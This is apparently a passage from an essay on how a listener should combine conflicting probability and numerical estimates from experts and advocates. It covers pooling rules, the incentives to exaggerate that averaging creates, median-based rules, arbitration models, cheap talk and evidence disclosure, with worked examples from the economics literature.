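| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

If both started at 1 per cent, the optimist's evidence divided the odds by about 10, while the pessimist's multiplied them by almost 900. The pessimist must have seen much stronger evidence, so the listener should end up near 47 per cent. If both started at 0.1 per cent, the optimist has learned nothing and the listener should believe the pessimist. The same two claims can justify any answer between them, depending on what the speakers thought before they saw their evidence. For a rare kind of disaster, a prior of 50 per cent is hard to defend, and so is the answer of 0.9 per cent that comes from it.

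Easwaran and colleagues give another example of the problem with an even prior. You have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a probability of 1 in 365. Alice tells you that it is either April 8th or April 9th, with equal probability. If you apply the formula to April 8th alone, Alice's 50 per cent counts as no information and you stay at 1 in 365. They avoid this by multiplying your probability by Alice's for each of the 365 days and then rescaling the results to add up to one, which correctly gives 50 per cent for April 8th.

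Multiplying odds also goes wrong when the evidence overlaps. Suppose two people who are each 60 per cent sure of something combine their opinions, and both move to 69 per cent. A third person, who is 80 per cent sure, then consults both of them and multiplies all three odds. She arrives at 95 per cent, when the three original opinions justify only 90 per cent, because she has counted the first two people's evidence twice. A similar problem arises when opposing lawyers have read the same documents.

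*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to settle disagreements between experts. This works only if the experts' probabilities reflect their evidence. In the derivation by Easwaran and colleagues, a speaker's stated probability of 90 per cent is evidence for a claim because such speakers say 90 per cent more often when the claim is true than when it is false. If an advocate would say 90 per cent in either case, the listener learns nothing from it and should not change their mind.

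### Pushing the average away from the prior

Most forecasters have some evidence in common and some of their own. An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see the coin land heads once, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the correct combined probability is 2/3, which is also their average. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct probability is 3/4, higher than either expert's figure. Multiplying the experts' odds gives 4/5, which is too high because both flips are evidence about the same unknown chance of heads.

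An average of honest forecasts therefore tends to be too close to the prior, since each forecaster lacks some of what the others know. Forecast aggregators often correct for this by *extremizing*, or pushing the average further from the prior. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) imagine someone who knows that economic growth has historically averaged 3 per cent and finds forecasts of 3.5, 1.5 and −1 per cent. The average forecast is 1.3 per cent. Increasing its distance from 3 per cent by half, for example, gives 0.5 per cent.

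Neyman and Roughgarden also calculate how much different rules are guaranteed to improve on the prior, as a share of the improvement available to someone with all the experts' information. They assume, roughly, that each expert's information is worth less once you have the other's. With two experts, believing one at random guarantees half. The midpoint guarantees 70.6 per cent, and no rule that uses only the two forecasts can guarantee more. A listener who also knows the prior can guarantee 76.0 per cent by extremizing. So the midpoint is a good default for someone who hears two honest experts and knows nothing else.

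No rule for combining the experts' probabilities works if their information is useful only when pooled. Suppose two people each see one fair coin flip, and the question is whether the flips match. Each will say 50 per cent, though they would know the answer if they shared what they saw.

To extremize, the listener must know which way to move the midpoint. A midpoint of 45 per cent should move up if the prior was 1 per cent and down if it was 50 per cent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore argues for including the prior in the formula. It also finds that the more information the experts share, the less extremizing is justified, and the more often it is better to move the average back toward the prior. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) instead defines extremizing as moving away from 50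 per cent. It proves for its model that when forecasters know different amounts, their average is more likely than not to need extremizing, but there are exceptions.

These results are about forecasters who report what they believe. If advocates have already overstated their cases, extremizing would exaggerate them further.

### The cost of choosing the wrong rule

A listener often can't tell which situation applies. To measure how much a wrong guess matters, Tammet and colleagues simulate a gambler who bets on yes-or-no questions at even odds, dividing all the money between yes and no according to the pooled probability. When the sources had independent evidence, a gambler who averaged had about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplied. When only one source applied, a gambler who multiplied had about 1/360 as much as one who averaged.

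The geometric mean was the safest of the three rules. It did almost as well as the arithmetic mean when the arithmetic mean was right, and better than the arithmetic mean when multiplying was right. But in the simulation with independent evidence, no source gave a probability below 5 per cent, and the three rules differ much more when one source gives 0.1 per cent.

### Averaging several linked claims

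Advocates usually give reasons for a conclusion, and those reasons often contain numbers. A listener who averages all the numbers may get an inconsistent set. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
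|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The averages are inconsistent even though each expert's own figures are consistent. Multiplying the average number of workers, 30 million, by the average output per worker, 103,000 euros, gives a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but the average GDP estimate is 3,016 billion. The gap arises because the experts who expect more workers expect each to produce less. The medians are inconsistent too, since multiplying them gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

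The gap can be much larger when two advocates disagree in the same direction at every step. Suppose a campaigner says there is a 90 per cent chance that a flood will overtop an old dam this century, and a 50 per cent chance that the dam will then collapse. The dam's owner says 10 per cent and 2 per cent. If the dam can collapse in no other way, the campaigner's probability of a collapse is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the owner's is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Averaging the inputs gives 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13, while averaging the conclusions gives 0.226, which is almost twice as high.

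Either answer can be right. If one advocate is right about everything and the other wrong about everything, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the probability of a collapse is 0.226. If the campaigner could equally well be right about floods and wrong about the dam, either flood figure could go with either collapse figure, and the average of the four possible products is 0.13. The gap between the two answers grows as arguments get longer. If the advocates say 90 and 10 per cent at each of three steps, averaging the steps gives 12.5 per cent and averaging the conclusions gives 36.5 per cent.

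Logarithmic pooling has the same problem. It gives 50 per cent for the flood and 12.5 per cent for a collapse after a flood, which together imply 6.25 per cent for both, but pooling the two conclusions directly gives 3.9 per cent. Simple sums avoid this: if two lawyers disagree about medical bills and lost wages, the midpoints of the two items add up to the midpoint of the totals.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. Their theorem covers any problem in which at least three quantities constrain one another, as GDP, workers and output per worker do. They list six things one might want from a rule for combining estimates:

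- It works for any estimates, as long as each person's own estimates are consistent.
- The combined estimates are consistent too.
- It doesn't matter who submitted which estimates.
- If the group splits between two sets of estimates, the rule does not favour one because of what it contains.
- The combined figure for each quantity depends only on people's estimates of that quantity.
- If someone changes their estimates to match the group's, the group's estimates stay the same.

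No rule can meet all six requirements. Averaging fails the second in the GDP example, and it always fails the last. If half of a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone then switches from 10 to that average, the average rises. Dietrich and List think the last two requirements are the easiest to question. The group's figure for GDP could reasonably depend on what people think about workers and productivity. They defend both requirements mainly because a rule that breaks either can be manipulated.

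One way out is to choose some quantities as premises, combine the estimates of those, and calculate the rest. Dietrich and List suggest this for cases where some quantities clearly determine others, and in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014) they extend it to probabilities. For the dam, this means averaging the probabilities of a flood and of a collapse after a flood, which gives 13 per cent. The result is always consistent, but it depends on the choice of premises, and in an economy or a climate it may not be clear which quantities determine the others. Whoever chooses the premises can therefore influence the answer without changing anyone's estimates.

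Taking the median also avoids the problem if an odd number of speakers line up in the same order on every question. Suppose an engineer gives consistent figures for the flood and the collapse, and both lie between the owner's and the campaigner's. The median is then the engineer's figure each time, so the medians are consistent too. With only two advocates there is no middle speaker, and the listener has to decide which numbers to average.

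## How an averaging rule rewards exaggeration

Speakers who know that a listener will average their numbers have a reason to change them. Suppose a town council is thinking of banning cars from the high street and wants to know what percentage of the shops would close. The shopkeepers' spokeswoman thinks 60 per cent would, and a campaigner for the ban thinks 20 per cent would. The councillors can't judge the evidence, so they announce that they will take the midpoint. If both advocates are honest, the council will settle on 40 per cent.

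Each advocate wants the council to adopt the figure they believe. If the campaigner claims 20, the spokeswoman can get 60 by claiming 100. The campaigner expects this, but he would have to claim −60 to bring the midpoint back to 20. The lowest figure he can give is 0, so he claims that, and the council settles on 50. Neither advocate can now do better by changing only their own claim, a situation economists call a *Nash equilibrium*.

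The result is now 10 away from the spokeswoman's belief and 30 away from the campaigner's, instead of 20 from each, so she has gained and he has lost. But he would lose even more if he were honest while she exaggerated, because the council would then adopt her figure of 60.

In this game, advocates face no penalty for exaggerating, and the council always averages their claims. Advocates who risk embarrassment, or whose listener expects them to exaggerate, may behave differently.

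Now suppose the spokeswoman believes the true figure is 90 and the campaigner believes it is 55. Honest claims would give a midpoint of 72.5. She claims 100, the top of the scale, and he can bring the midpoint down to the 55 he wants by claiming 10, which is 45 points below what he believes. She would like to push it back up but can't claim more than 100.

| Beliefs | Honest midpoint | Equilibrium claims | Result |
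|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | 40 | 100 and 0 | 50 |
| 90 and 55 | 72.5 | 100 and 10 | 55 |
| 40 and 10 | 25 | 80 and 0 | 40 |
| 10 and 5 | 7.5 | 20 and 0 | 10 |
| 51 and 49 | 50 | 100 and 0 | 50 |

In every row, the result is the median of three numbers: the two beliefs and the centre of the scale. An advocate who still wants a higher result must already be claiming 100, since otherwise they would raise their claim, and one who still wants a lower result must be claiming 0. If the result is strictly between the two beliefs, the claims must therefore be 100 and 0, and the result is 50. If the result equals the higher belief, the other advocate still wants it lower and must be claiming 0, so the result can't be above 50. Likewise, the result can equal the lower belief only if that belief is at least 50. The result can't be above both beliefs or below both, because both advocates would change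 their claims to bring it back.

The advocates don't need to know much about each other to exaggerate this way. In the first example, claiming 100 is the spokeswoman's best choice as long as she expects the campaigner to claim 20 or less, and claiming 0 is his best choice as long as he expects her to claim 40 or more. The campaigner who believes 55, however, has to guess her claim to choose his own. If his guess is wrong by 10, the result misses his target by 5.

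Claims of 100 and 0 always bracket the truth, but they don't help the council find it, because the midpoint is 50 whether a third or two thirds of the shops will close.

### Whoever sets the scale

If the two beliefs are on opposite sides of the centre of the scale, the result is the centre, so whoever sets the scale determines the result. Suppose the beliefs are again 60 and 20, but the council refuses to consider any claim above 60. The spokeswoman claims 60, the campaigner claims 0, and the result is 30. If the scale ran from 0 to 120, as it might for a sum of money, they would claim 120 and 0, and the result would be 60.

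Many quantities have a minimum but no maximum. Suppose a seller believes a house is worth $100,000, a buyer believes it is worth $60,000, and a listener will average any two figures that are not negative. The seller claims $200,000, the buyer claims $0, and the average is $100,000. Because the buyer can't go below zero and the seller can go as high as necessary, the result always matches the higher belief. If the quantity has neither a minimum nor a maximum, like a company's future profit or loss, there is no equilibrium unless the advocates agree, because each can always answer the other with a more extreme number.

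Suppose two advocates believe that the chance of a disaster is 5 and 10 per cent, and each wants the listener, who averages their claims, to adopt their own figure. The less worried advocate can't claim less than 0, so the more worried one can claim 20 and bring the average to 10. Whenever both advocates put the risk below 50 per cent, the listener ends up with the higher of the two beliefs.

Some advocates just want the highest or lowest result they can get, whatever they believe. When two of them take opposite sides, they claim 100 and 0, so the average is always 50 and the listener learns nothing from it.

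### More speakers and unequal weights

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, solved the game for any number of people and any weights. They study collective choice rather than truth. For example, if taxpayers can each decide how to divide their taxes between two kinds of school, the overall division is an average of their decisions, weighted by how much tax they pay. They prove that the result is unique and that everyone votes for one end of the scale or the other, except possibly people whose preferred outcome is the result itself.

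With more than two equal speakers, the result is still a median, but it includes more fixed numbers. Two speakers give one fixed number, 50, and four give three: 25, 50 and 75. If the four speakers believe 20, 40, 60 and 80, the result is the median of all seven numbers, which is 50.

With two speakers and unequal weights, the fixed number is the percentage weight of the speaker with the higher belief. If the council gives the campaigner three quarters of the weight, the fixed number and the result are both 25, whereas honest claims would have given 30. If the council gives the spokeswoman three quarters of the weight, she claims 80, he claims 0, and she gets exactly 60.

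In large groups, the average often depends only on how many speakers are on each side. If seven speakers out of ten believe 90 and the other three believe 10, the seven claim 100, the three claim 0, and the average is 70. If the seven believed 75 and the three believed 5, the average would still be 70, although the average of their actual beliefs would drop from 66 to 54. Inviting one more speaker to join the larger side can raise the result without adding any evidence.

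Renault and Trannoy thank the economist Hervé Moulin for suggesting the median formula. In 1980 Moulin studied voting by people with *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each person has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. He showed that any rule that treats everyone alike and never gives anyone a reason to misreport their favourite must take the median of the reported numbers and some other numbers fixed in advance. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, calls this Moulin's "phantom voters" result, because the fixed numbers work like the votes of people who don't exist.

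The council could therefore drop averaging, ask both advocates for their honest figures, and take the median of those figures and 50. Neither advocate could gain by lying, and the results would be the same as when both exaggerate and the council averages. The council would also learn that the advocates really believe 60 and 20. But if it used this to settle on 40 instead of 50, the spokeswoman would again have a reason to say 100.

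### Which rules resist manipulation

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the result can move it toward their own view by misreporting. They prove that a rule that accepts any consistent set of estimates is non-manipulable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, it combines the estimates of each quantity separately, which is one of the six requirements above. Second, if someone's estimate moves closer to the result, the result does not change. Third, if someone who agrees with the result changes their estimate, the result does not move further in that direction than the estimate did.

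Averaging fails because the average changes whenever any one estimate changes. The median meets all three conditions. Rules that always pick, say, the lowest or second-lowest claim also meet them, but these rules favour one side.

Suppose the council also hears from an economist, who believes that 30 per cent of the shops would close. The median of 20, 30 and 60 is 30. If the spokeswoman says 100 instead of 60, the median is still 30. She could change it only by claiming less than 30, which would lower it when she wants it higher. Likewise, the campaigner, who wants it lower, could only raise it. The economist gets the result she wants by being honest.

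With averaging, even the economist, who only wants the council to get the right answer, would have to lie. Once the advocates have claimed 100 and 0, an honest answer of 30 from her would make the average about 43. She can get the average closest to 30 by claiming 0, as the campaigner does, which makes it about 33.

The median protects the council against people who want the result to match their beliefs, but less well against people who want it as high or as low as possible. If the economist secretly worked for the shopkeepers, she could claim 60 and raise the median from 30 to 60. A higher claim wouldn't raise it any further, because the spokeswoman's claim would then be in the middle. The median also depends on how many people each side sends. If the shopkeepers send two people who both say 100 and the campaigner says 0, the median is 100, which is further from the truth than the average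 of 67 unless nearly all the shops are going to close.

Taking the median can also reward exaggeration when quantities are linked, such as the probability of a flood and the probability that a dam will then collapse. Suppose three engineers put the first at 90, 10 and 90 per cent and the second at 10, 90 and 90 per cent. Both medians are 90, so the listener puts the probability of a collapse at 81 per cent. The first engineer thinks it is only 9 per cent. By claiming that the probability of a flood is 10 per cent, he can bring the first median down to 10 and the overall answer down to his own 9. Dietrich and List prove that if at least three quantities constrain one another, every rule that gives consistent answers and treats both people and estimates evenhandedly can be manipulated. They add that people may not always do so, depending on how much they know about the others' judgments and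 whether they care about being truthful.

Speakers who give ranges instead of single figures can also manipulate rules that average the ends and treat everyone alike. Miller shows that a listener can instead take the median of the lower ends and, separately, the median of the upper ends. Ranges of 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 then combine into 2 to 5.

### Why the median doesn't help with two speakers

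The median of two claims is their midpoint, so a listener who takes the median of two speakers' claims is still averaging. Dietrich and List mention some alternatives for an even number of people. The listener could always take the lower of the two middle claims, but with two speakers that means always believing the campaigner. The listener could also accept the whole range between the claims, which leaves the question open, or pick one of the two claims at random.

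Picking one advocate's claim at random removes the reason to exaggerate for advocates who want the listener to share their beliefs. If the council picks the spokeswoman's claim, she wants it to be 60, and if it picks the campaigner's, her claim has no effect. So both are honest, and the council ends up with 60 or 20. If the truth is 25, the random choice is wrong by 20 on average, and the midpoint of the exaggerated claims is wrong by 25. If the truth is 40, the random choice is still wrong by 20 on average, but the midpoint is wrong by only 10. The random choice is much worse when the advocates want the result to be as high or as low as possible, because the council ends up believing either 0 or 100.

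The other way to make the median work is to add a third speaker. If two opposed advocates claim 0 and 100, the median is whatever number the third speaker gives, so the council has in effect let that person decide. This works well if the third speaker is an estimator, but a listener who could reliably identify an estimator would hardly need the advocates' numbers.

### What people do in the laboratory

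Marchese and Montefiori (2011) point out in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* that theories of averaging disagree about how much people will misreport. Several experiments have tested this by giving each participant a target number and paying them more the closer the group's result is to it. Because participants have no evidence to interpret, these experiments can show how people respond to a rule, but not whether the results would be true.

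De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, put students at the University of Milano-Bicocca in groups of 21 and gave each a target from 0 to 20. Each student then chose a number on the same scale, and the group's average was the result. When the students knew that the targets covered the whole scale, they chose the extreme on their own side 44.4 per cent of the time and their true target only 8.9 per cent of the time. Students with targets near the ends chose the extreme more often than those with targets near the centre.

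The students had to learn to exaggerate. In the first five rounds, before they saw any results, only about a quarter of their choices were extreme. In the version where they didn't know how the targets were spread, the share rose from 30 to 51 per cent over the first five rounds with feedback. The results settled near 10, the centre of the scale, as the theory predicts, but this is weak support because the targets were spread evenly, so honest choices would also have averaged about 10.

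Honest choices were more common in another group of 84 students, where the result was the median, but they still made up only 19.6 per cent, and experience didn't raise the share. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found almost the same thing in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. They had 120 participants in groups of five divide a budget among three projects, using either the average or a median scaled so that the shares added up to the whole budget. People voted honestly 6.18 per cent of the time with the average and 18.96 per cent with the median. In groups that used the average and whose members didn't know one another's targets, honest votes fell from 21 per cent in the first round to about 2 per cent in the fifth.

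These low figures are less damaging to the median than they look, because most people's votes don't affect a median and they can misreport without changing anything. Puppe and Rollmann found that about 60 per cent of votes under the median rule were as good for the voter as any other vote would have been if everyone else was honest. When participants knew one another's targets, those whose votes could decide the result were honest 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the rest. The group's result exactly matched the result that honest voting would have given in 13.5 per cent of rounds with the median and never with the average. Participants earned about 18 per cent more per round with the median. The scaled median can be manipulated in theory, but none of the participants who could have done this worked out how.

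Puppe and Rollmann describe another theoretical flaw in the median. If everyone claims the same wrong number, no one person can change the median, so nobody has a reason to correct their own claim. Puppe and Rollmann found little sign that this caused trouble in practice.

A popular compromise between the average and the median is to drop the most extreme claims and average the rest. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, show in theory and in an experiment that people keep exaggerating unless the rule drops nearly everything. Suppose five people believe the answer is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the listener drops the highest and lowest claims. Honest claims give an average of 50. If the person who believes 70 says 100 instead, the listener drops the 100 but counts the 90, and the average rises to about 57. The rule can't be used with only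 two advocates, because dropping the highest and lowest claims leaves none to average.

### Ratings and apparent polarization

Customer ratings are a familiar example of averaging by people who can't check the evidence. *Adjusting for Extreme Ratings* (2023) describes two studies in which people relied on the mean when judging products from their ratings. On average, their judgments didn't change significantly when extreme ratings were removed without changing the mean, when suspicious ratings were flagged, or when people were warned about fake reviews.

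Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found how badly averaging can go wrong when a scale has no reasonable limits. They studied ERC-8004, a system of public blockchain records where clients can rate AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and payments on their own. The system accepts ratings of almost any size, and its summary function returns their plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

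Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but not smaller ones. If an agent has 10 ratings with an average of 85, five ratings of 100 will raise it to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a typical agent needs only one such rating to reach 90. Posting a rating costs about five cents on the most expensive of the three blockchains they studied and less than half a cent on the others.

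They recommend a median or trimmed average instead, because an attacker would have to control about half the ratings to move a median at will. But on two of the blockchains, more than 90 per cent of the ratings came from reviewers whose accounts traced back to shared sources of money, which suggests that a few people were behind many of them. A median of those ratings would be no safer than an average. ERC-8004's designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer reputation systems needed for this don't yet exist.

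Averaging can also make people look more divided than they are. In the last row of the table above, advocates who believe 51 and 49 claim 100 and 0, so two people who almost agree appear totally opposed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, find a milder form of this in a model where people are penalized for misreporting. People post opinions on several networks, a platform combines them into one consensus, and everyone wants that consensus to match their own view. In equilibrium, each person who disagrees with the consensus and has any influence on a network posts an opinion there that is further from the consensus than their true opinion. In one numerical example, six people's true opinions span a range of 2.5, while their posts span 3.63 on one network and 3.83 on the other.

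In the model, the people who exaggerate most are those with the most influence relative to their penalty for misreporting. If their opinions are typical of the group, their exaggerations cancel out and the consensus is the same as if everyone had been honest. If their opinions are extreme, they pull the consensus toward them. In the six-person example, the most extreme person has the smallest penalty for misreporting, and the consensus moves from 0.08 to 0.23.

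## How a listener can correct for exaggeration

A listener who knew how far each advocate had exaggerated could simply undo it, but the claims themselves don't show this. Suppose that advocate A wants the listener to settle on a high number and claims 150, while advocate B wants a low number and claims 87.5. Assume for now that both know the true value. Call A's exaggeration eA and B's exaggeration eB. Then

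claim A − claim B = eA + eB

midpoint − true value = (eA − eB)/2

The claims are 62.5 apart, so the two exaggerations add up to 62.5. As with the Potts appraisals, the gap doesn't show where the true value lies between 87.5 and 150. The midpoint, 118.75, is correct only if each advocate exaggerated by 31.25.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, because several answers fit the data and more data of the same kind won't rule any of them out. Suppose the listener hears the same two advocates in a thousand disputes, and each exaggerates by a fixed amount. The listener could raise every estimate of the truth by 10, assume that A exaggerates by 10 less and B by 10 more, and explain all two thousand claims just as well.

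One fact from outside the claims can be enough to correct for exaggeration. If the listener learns that A exaggerates four times as much as B, A's exaggeration must be 50 and B's 12.5, so the true value is 100. If the truth comes out in one of the thousand disputes, the listener can work out both exaggerations and correct the other 999.

### If exaggeration is costly

A listener may be able to work out the exaggerations from what they cost. In a model by Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, two parties state claims to an arbitrator, who wants to award the true value but doesn't know it. Both parties do. A wants the award to be as high as possible and B wants it as low as possible. A claim that is a distance d from the truth costs the party that makes it

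(γ/2) × d²

Fluet and Gabuthy think of a claim as a story backed by documents and experts. The story has to be more elaborate the further it is from the truth. The number γ measures how hard it is for a party to exaggerate, so someone with persuasive documents or skill at rhetoric has a low γ.

Suppose the listener gives A's claim a weight of λ and B's claim the remaining 1 − λ. If A raises her claim by one unit, the award rises by λ. The extra unit costs her about γA × d, where d is her claim's distance from the truth. She stops when this cost equals the gain, so she exaggerates by λ/γA. By the same reasoning, B exaggerates by (1 − λ)/γB. Each party exaggerates more when the listener gives its claim more weight, and less when exaggeration costs it more.

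Let the true value be 100, γA = 0.01 and γB = 0.04, so that exaggerating is four times as hard for B. If the listener always takes the midpoint, each claim has a weight of one half. A exaggerates by 0.5/0.01 = 50 and claims 150, while B exaggerates by 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 and claims 87.5. The listener therefore believes 118.75, which is too high by 18.75. This error is half the difference between the exaggerations, and it favours the party that finds exaggerating easier.

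The listener can do better by choosing weights that make the exaggerations cancel. They cancel when λ × λ/γA = (1 − λ) × (1 − λ)/γB, and solving this for λ gives

λ = √γA / (√γA + √γB)

Here λ = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. A now exaggerates by 33.3 and claims 133.3, while B exaggerates by 16.7 and claims 83.3. One third of 133.3 plus two thirds of 83.3 is 100, the true value. Because the weights depend on square roots, a party for whom exaggerating is four times as hard gets twice the weight.

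If the two costs are equal, the weights are equal too, and the midpoint is exactly right. With γ = 0.01 on both sides, the parties claim 150 and 50, and a listener who splits the difference correctly believes 100. Each party spends 12.5 on exaggerating and gains nothing, but a party that stopped while the other continued would lose 25.

The listener could also keep equal weights and subtract 18.75 from the midpoint. This also gives 100, because a fixed deduction doesn't change what a party gains from raising or lowering its claim. Both methods require the listener to know how hard it is for each party to exaggerate. Suppose it is equally hard for both, with γ = 0.01, but the listener wrongly thinks it is four times as hard for B and gives A a weight of one third. A claims 133.3, B claims 33.3, and the listener believes 66.7. Using the midpoint would have given the true value, 100.

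The listener can partly check their assumptions by looking at the gap between the claims. In Fluet and Gabuthy's solution, the gap is always 1/√(γAγB), whatever the true value. With costs of 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, it should be 50, so a gap of 100 shows that some assumption is wrong. But the gap would also be 50 if the two costs were swapped. Claims of 133.3 and 83.3 would then mean that the true value was 116.7, so the listener still has to know which party finds exaggeration easier.

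### Choosing one side's figure

In *conventional arbitration*, the kind described so far, the arbitrator can award any amount between the claims. In *final-offer arbitration*, the arbitrator must choose one side's claim unchanged. Supporters argue that this discourages exaggeration, because an arbitrator who can't compromise is likely to reject an extreme claim.

Fluet and Gabuthy find that making the arbitrator choose one of the two claims reduces exaggeration overall, but it can also stop him from awarding the true value. With the same costs as before, A claims 120 and B claims 80. The exaggerations have to be equal, because a party whose claim was further from the truth would be certain to lose. The arbitrator can work out that the true value is 100, but he has to award 120 or 80. Since both are wrong by 20, he has no reason to prefer either, and in equilibrium he chooses A's claim one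 time in five.

| Listener's rule | A claims | B claims | Result | Total cost of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 150 | 87.5 | 118.75 | 15.6 |
| One-third weight on A | 133.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Choose one claim | 120 | 80 | 120 or 80 | 10 |

Final-offer arbitration saves the parties 1.1 in costs compared with using the correct weights, but its award is always wrong by 20. The average award is 88, so the rule favours B, who finds exaggerating harder. If both parties find exaggerating equally hard, final-offer arbitration saves nothing and is still less accurate. Fluet and Gabuthy conclude that conventional arbitration is better if accuracy matters a lot or if the parties are about equally good at exaggerating.

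That conclusion depends on the arbitrator correcting perfectly for exaggeration, which real arbitrators may not do. Fluet and Gabuthy also assume that both parties know the true value, that everyone knows how costly exaggeration is for each party, and that the arbitrator has no evidence of his own. They consider only solutions in which the weights don't depend on what the parties claim. They concede that each party probably knows things the other doesn't, and that some of what parties say costs them nothing.

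If the parties are sincere but mistaken, the correction removes the exaggeration and leaves the mistakes. Suppose A believes 110, B believes 95, and each is reluctant to depart from what it believes. A listener who uses the correct weights arrives at one third of 110 plus two thirds of 95, which is 100. This estimate is a weighted average of the two beliefs, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

### If talk is free

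In Fluet and Gabuthy's model, claims grow without limit as advocates lose less by exaggerating. If they lose nothing, the listener can't correct a claim by subtracting the usual exaggeration. Suppose an expert wants the listener to believe a number 10 higher than the truth, which is 50. If the listener believes whatever the expert says, the expert says 60. If the listener starts deducting 10, the expert says 70. Each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, until the claims no longer help the listener estimate the truth.

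Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when an expert and a listener always want different results, the listener can learn only which of a limited number of ranges contains the truth, as Valsecchi explains in the survey *Learning from Experts* (2018). Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the expert still wants the listener to believe a number 10 too high. She can credibly say either "below 30" or "above 30", and the listener then takes the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the truth is exactly 30, she wants the listener to believe 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so she doesn't care which she says. If the truth is lower, she prefers the listener to believe 15, and if it is higher, she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. She can't credibly be more precise than this. If she wanted the listener to be 25 or more too high, nothing she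 said would be informative.

Krishna and Morgan (2001) show in *A model of expertise* that a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other never benefits from the second if both are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the decision maker can't learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once, but may be able to if the experts can rebut each other.

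Valsecchi describes another solution, which Marco Battaglini found in 2002. If the question has several dimensions and at least two experts know the answer perfectly, a listener can learn everything, no matter how strongly the experts disagree with the listener about what to do. The listener relies on each expert only for the part of the question on which that expert has nothing to gain by lying. But Battaglini later showed that the listener can't learn everything if the experts' own information is noisy. The listener then wants to average their reports to reduce the noise, and averaging makes it easier for the experts to mislead.

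None of these listeners splits the difference. They use the experts' incentives to work out what each statement could mean.

### Evidence that the listener can check

Advocates often have documents as well as opinions, and they may be able to hide a document but not fake one. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition between such advocates to bring out everything relevant.

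Suppose a house seller has an inspector's report that scores the house from 0 to 100, and can show it or keep quiet. A sceptical buyer assumes that a seller who keeps quiet has something to hide. A seller with a score of 100 will show it. The buyer will then take silence to mean a score below 100, so a seller with 99 will show it too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until only a seller with a score of 0 would keep quiet. The buyer can therefore learn the truth from one self-interested seller, but only if the buyer knows that the report exists and what the seller wants.

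A naive buyer who draws no conclusion from a seller's silence sees only the good reports and pays too much. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advocates does not generally protect such a listener, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If every document helps one side or the other, and both sides have all the documents, then whenever one side hides a document, the other wants to produce it.

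Producing evidence can also be expensive, and an advocate may not have any. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that adding a second advocate can then leave the listener worse off, even if the two are opposed. Suppose an advocate has mildly favourable evidence that is expensive to present. If she keeps quiet, the listener will think less of her case than it deserves, so on her own she might pay to present it. If she has a rival, she expects the rival's evidence to bring the listener closer to the truth on average, so she has less reason to pay. The rival reasons in the same way, and the listener may learn less from both than from one.

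The effect reverses if hiding evidence is more expensive than disclosing it, for instance because regulators punish concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that Honda received in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An advocate who hides bad evidence benefits when the listener thinks too well of her. She expects a rival's evidence to correct that impression, so she gains less by hiding and is more likely to disclose. A second advocate then helps the listener both by supplying evidence and by making the first more open. Courts that hope to learn more from opposing lawyers therefore have a reason to punish concealment and keep the cost of presenting evidence low.

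Advocates sometimes decide which evidence will exist, for example by choosing which studies to pay for. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, assume that studies are free and that everyone sees the results. In their example, two companies each sell a drug with a 20 per cent chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can test its own drug or do nothing.

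If neither company tests its own drug, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent, because some of the cautious patients find a drug that works for them. But a company that tests alone sells to only 20 per cent, while its rival sells to 40. So neither tests, and competition leaves patients with no information. If each company could test the other's drug, both would, and patients would learn everything.

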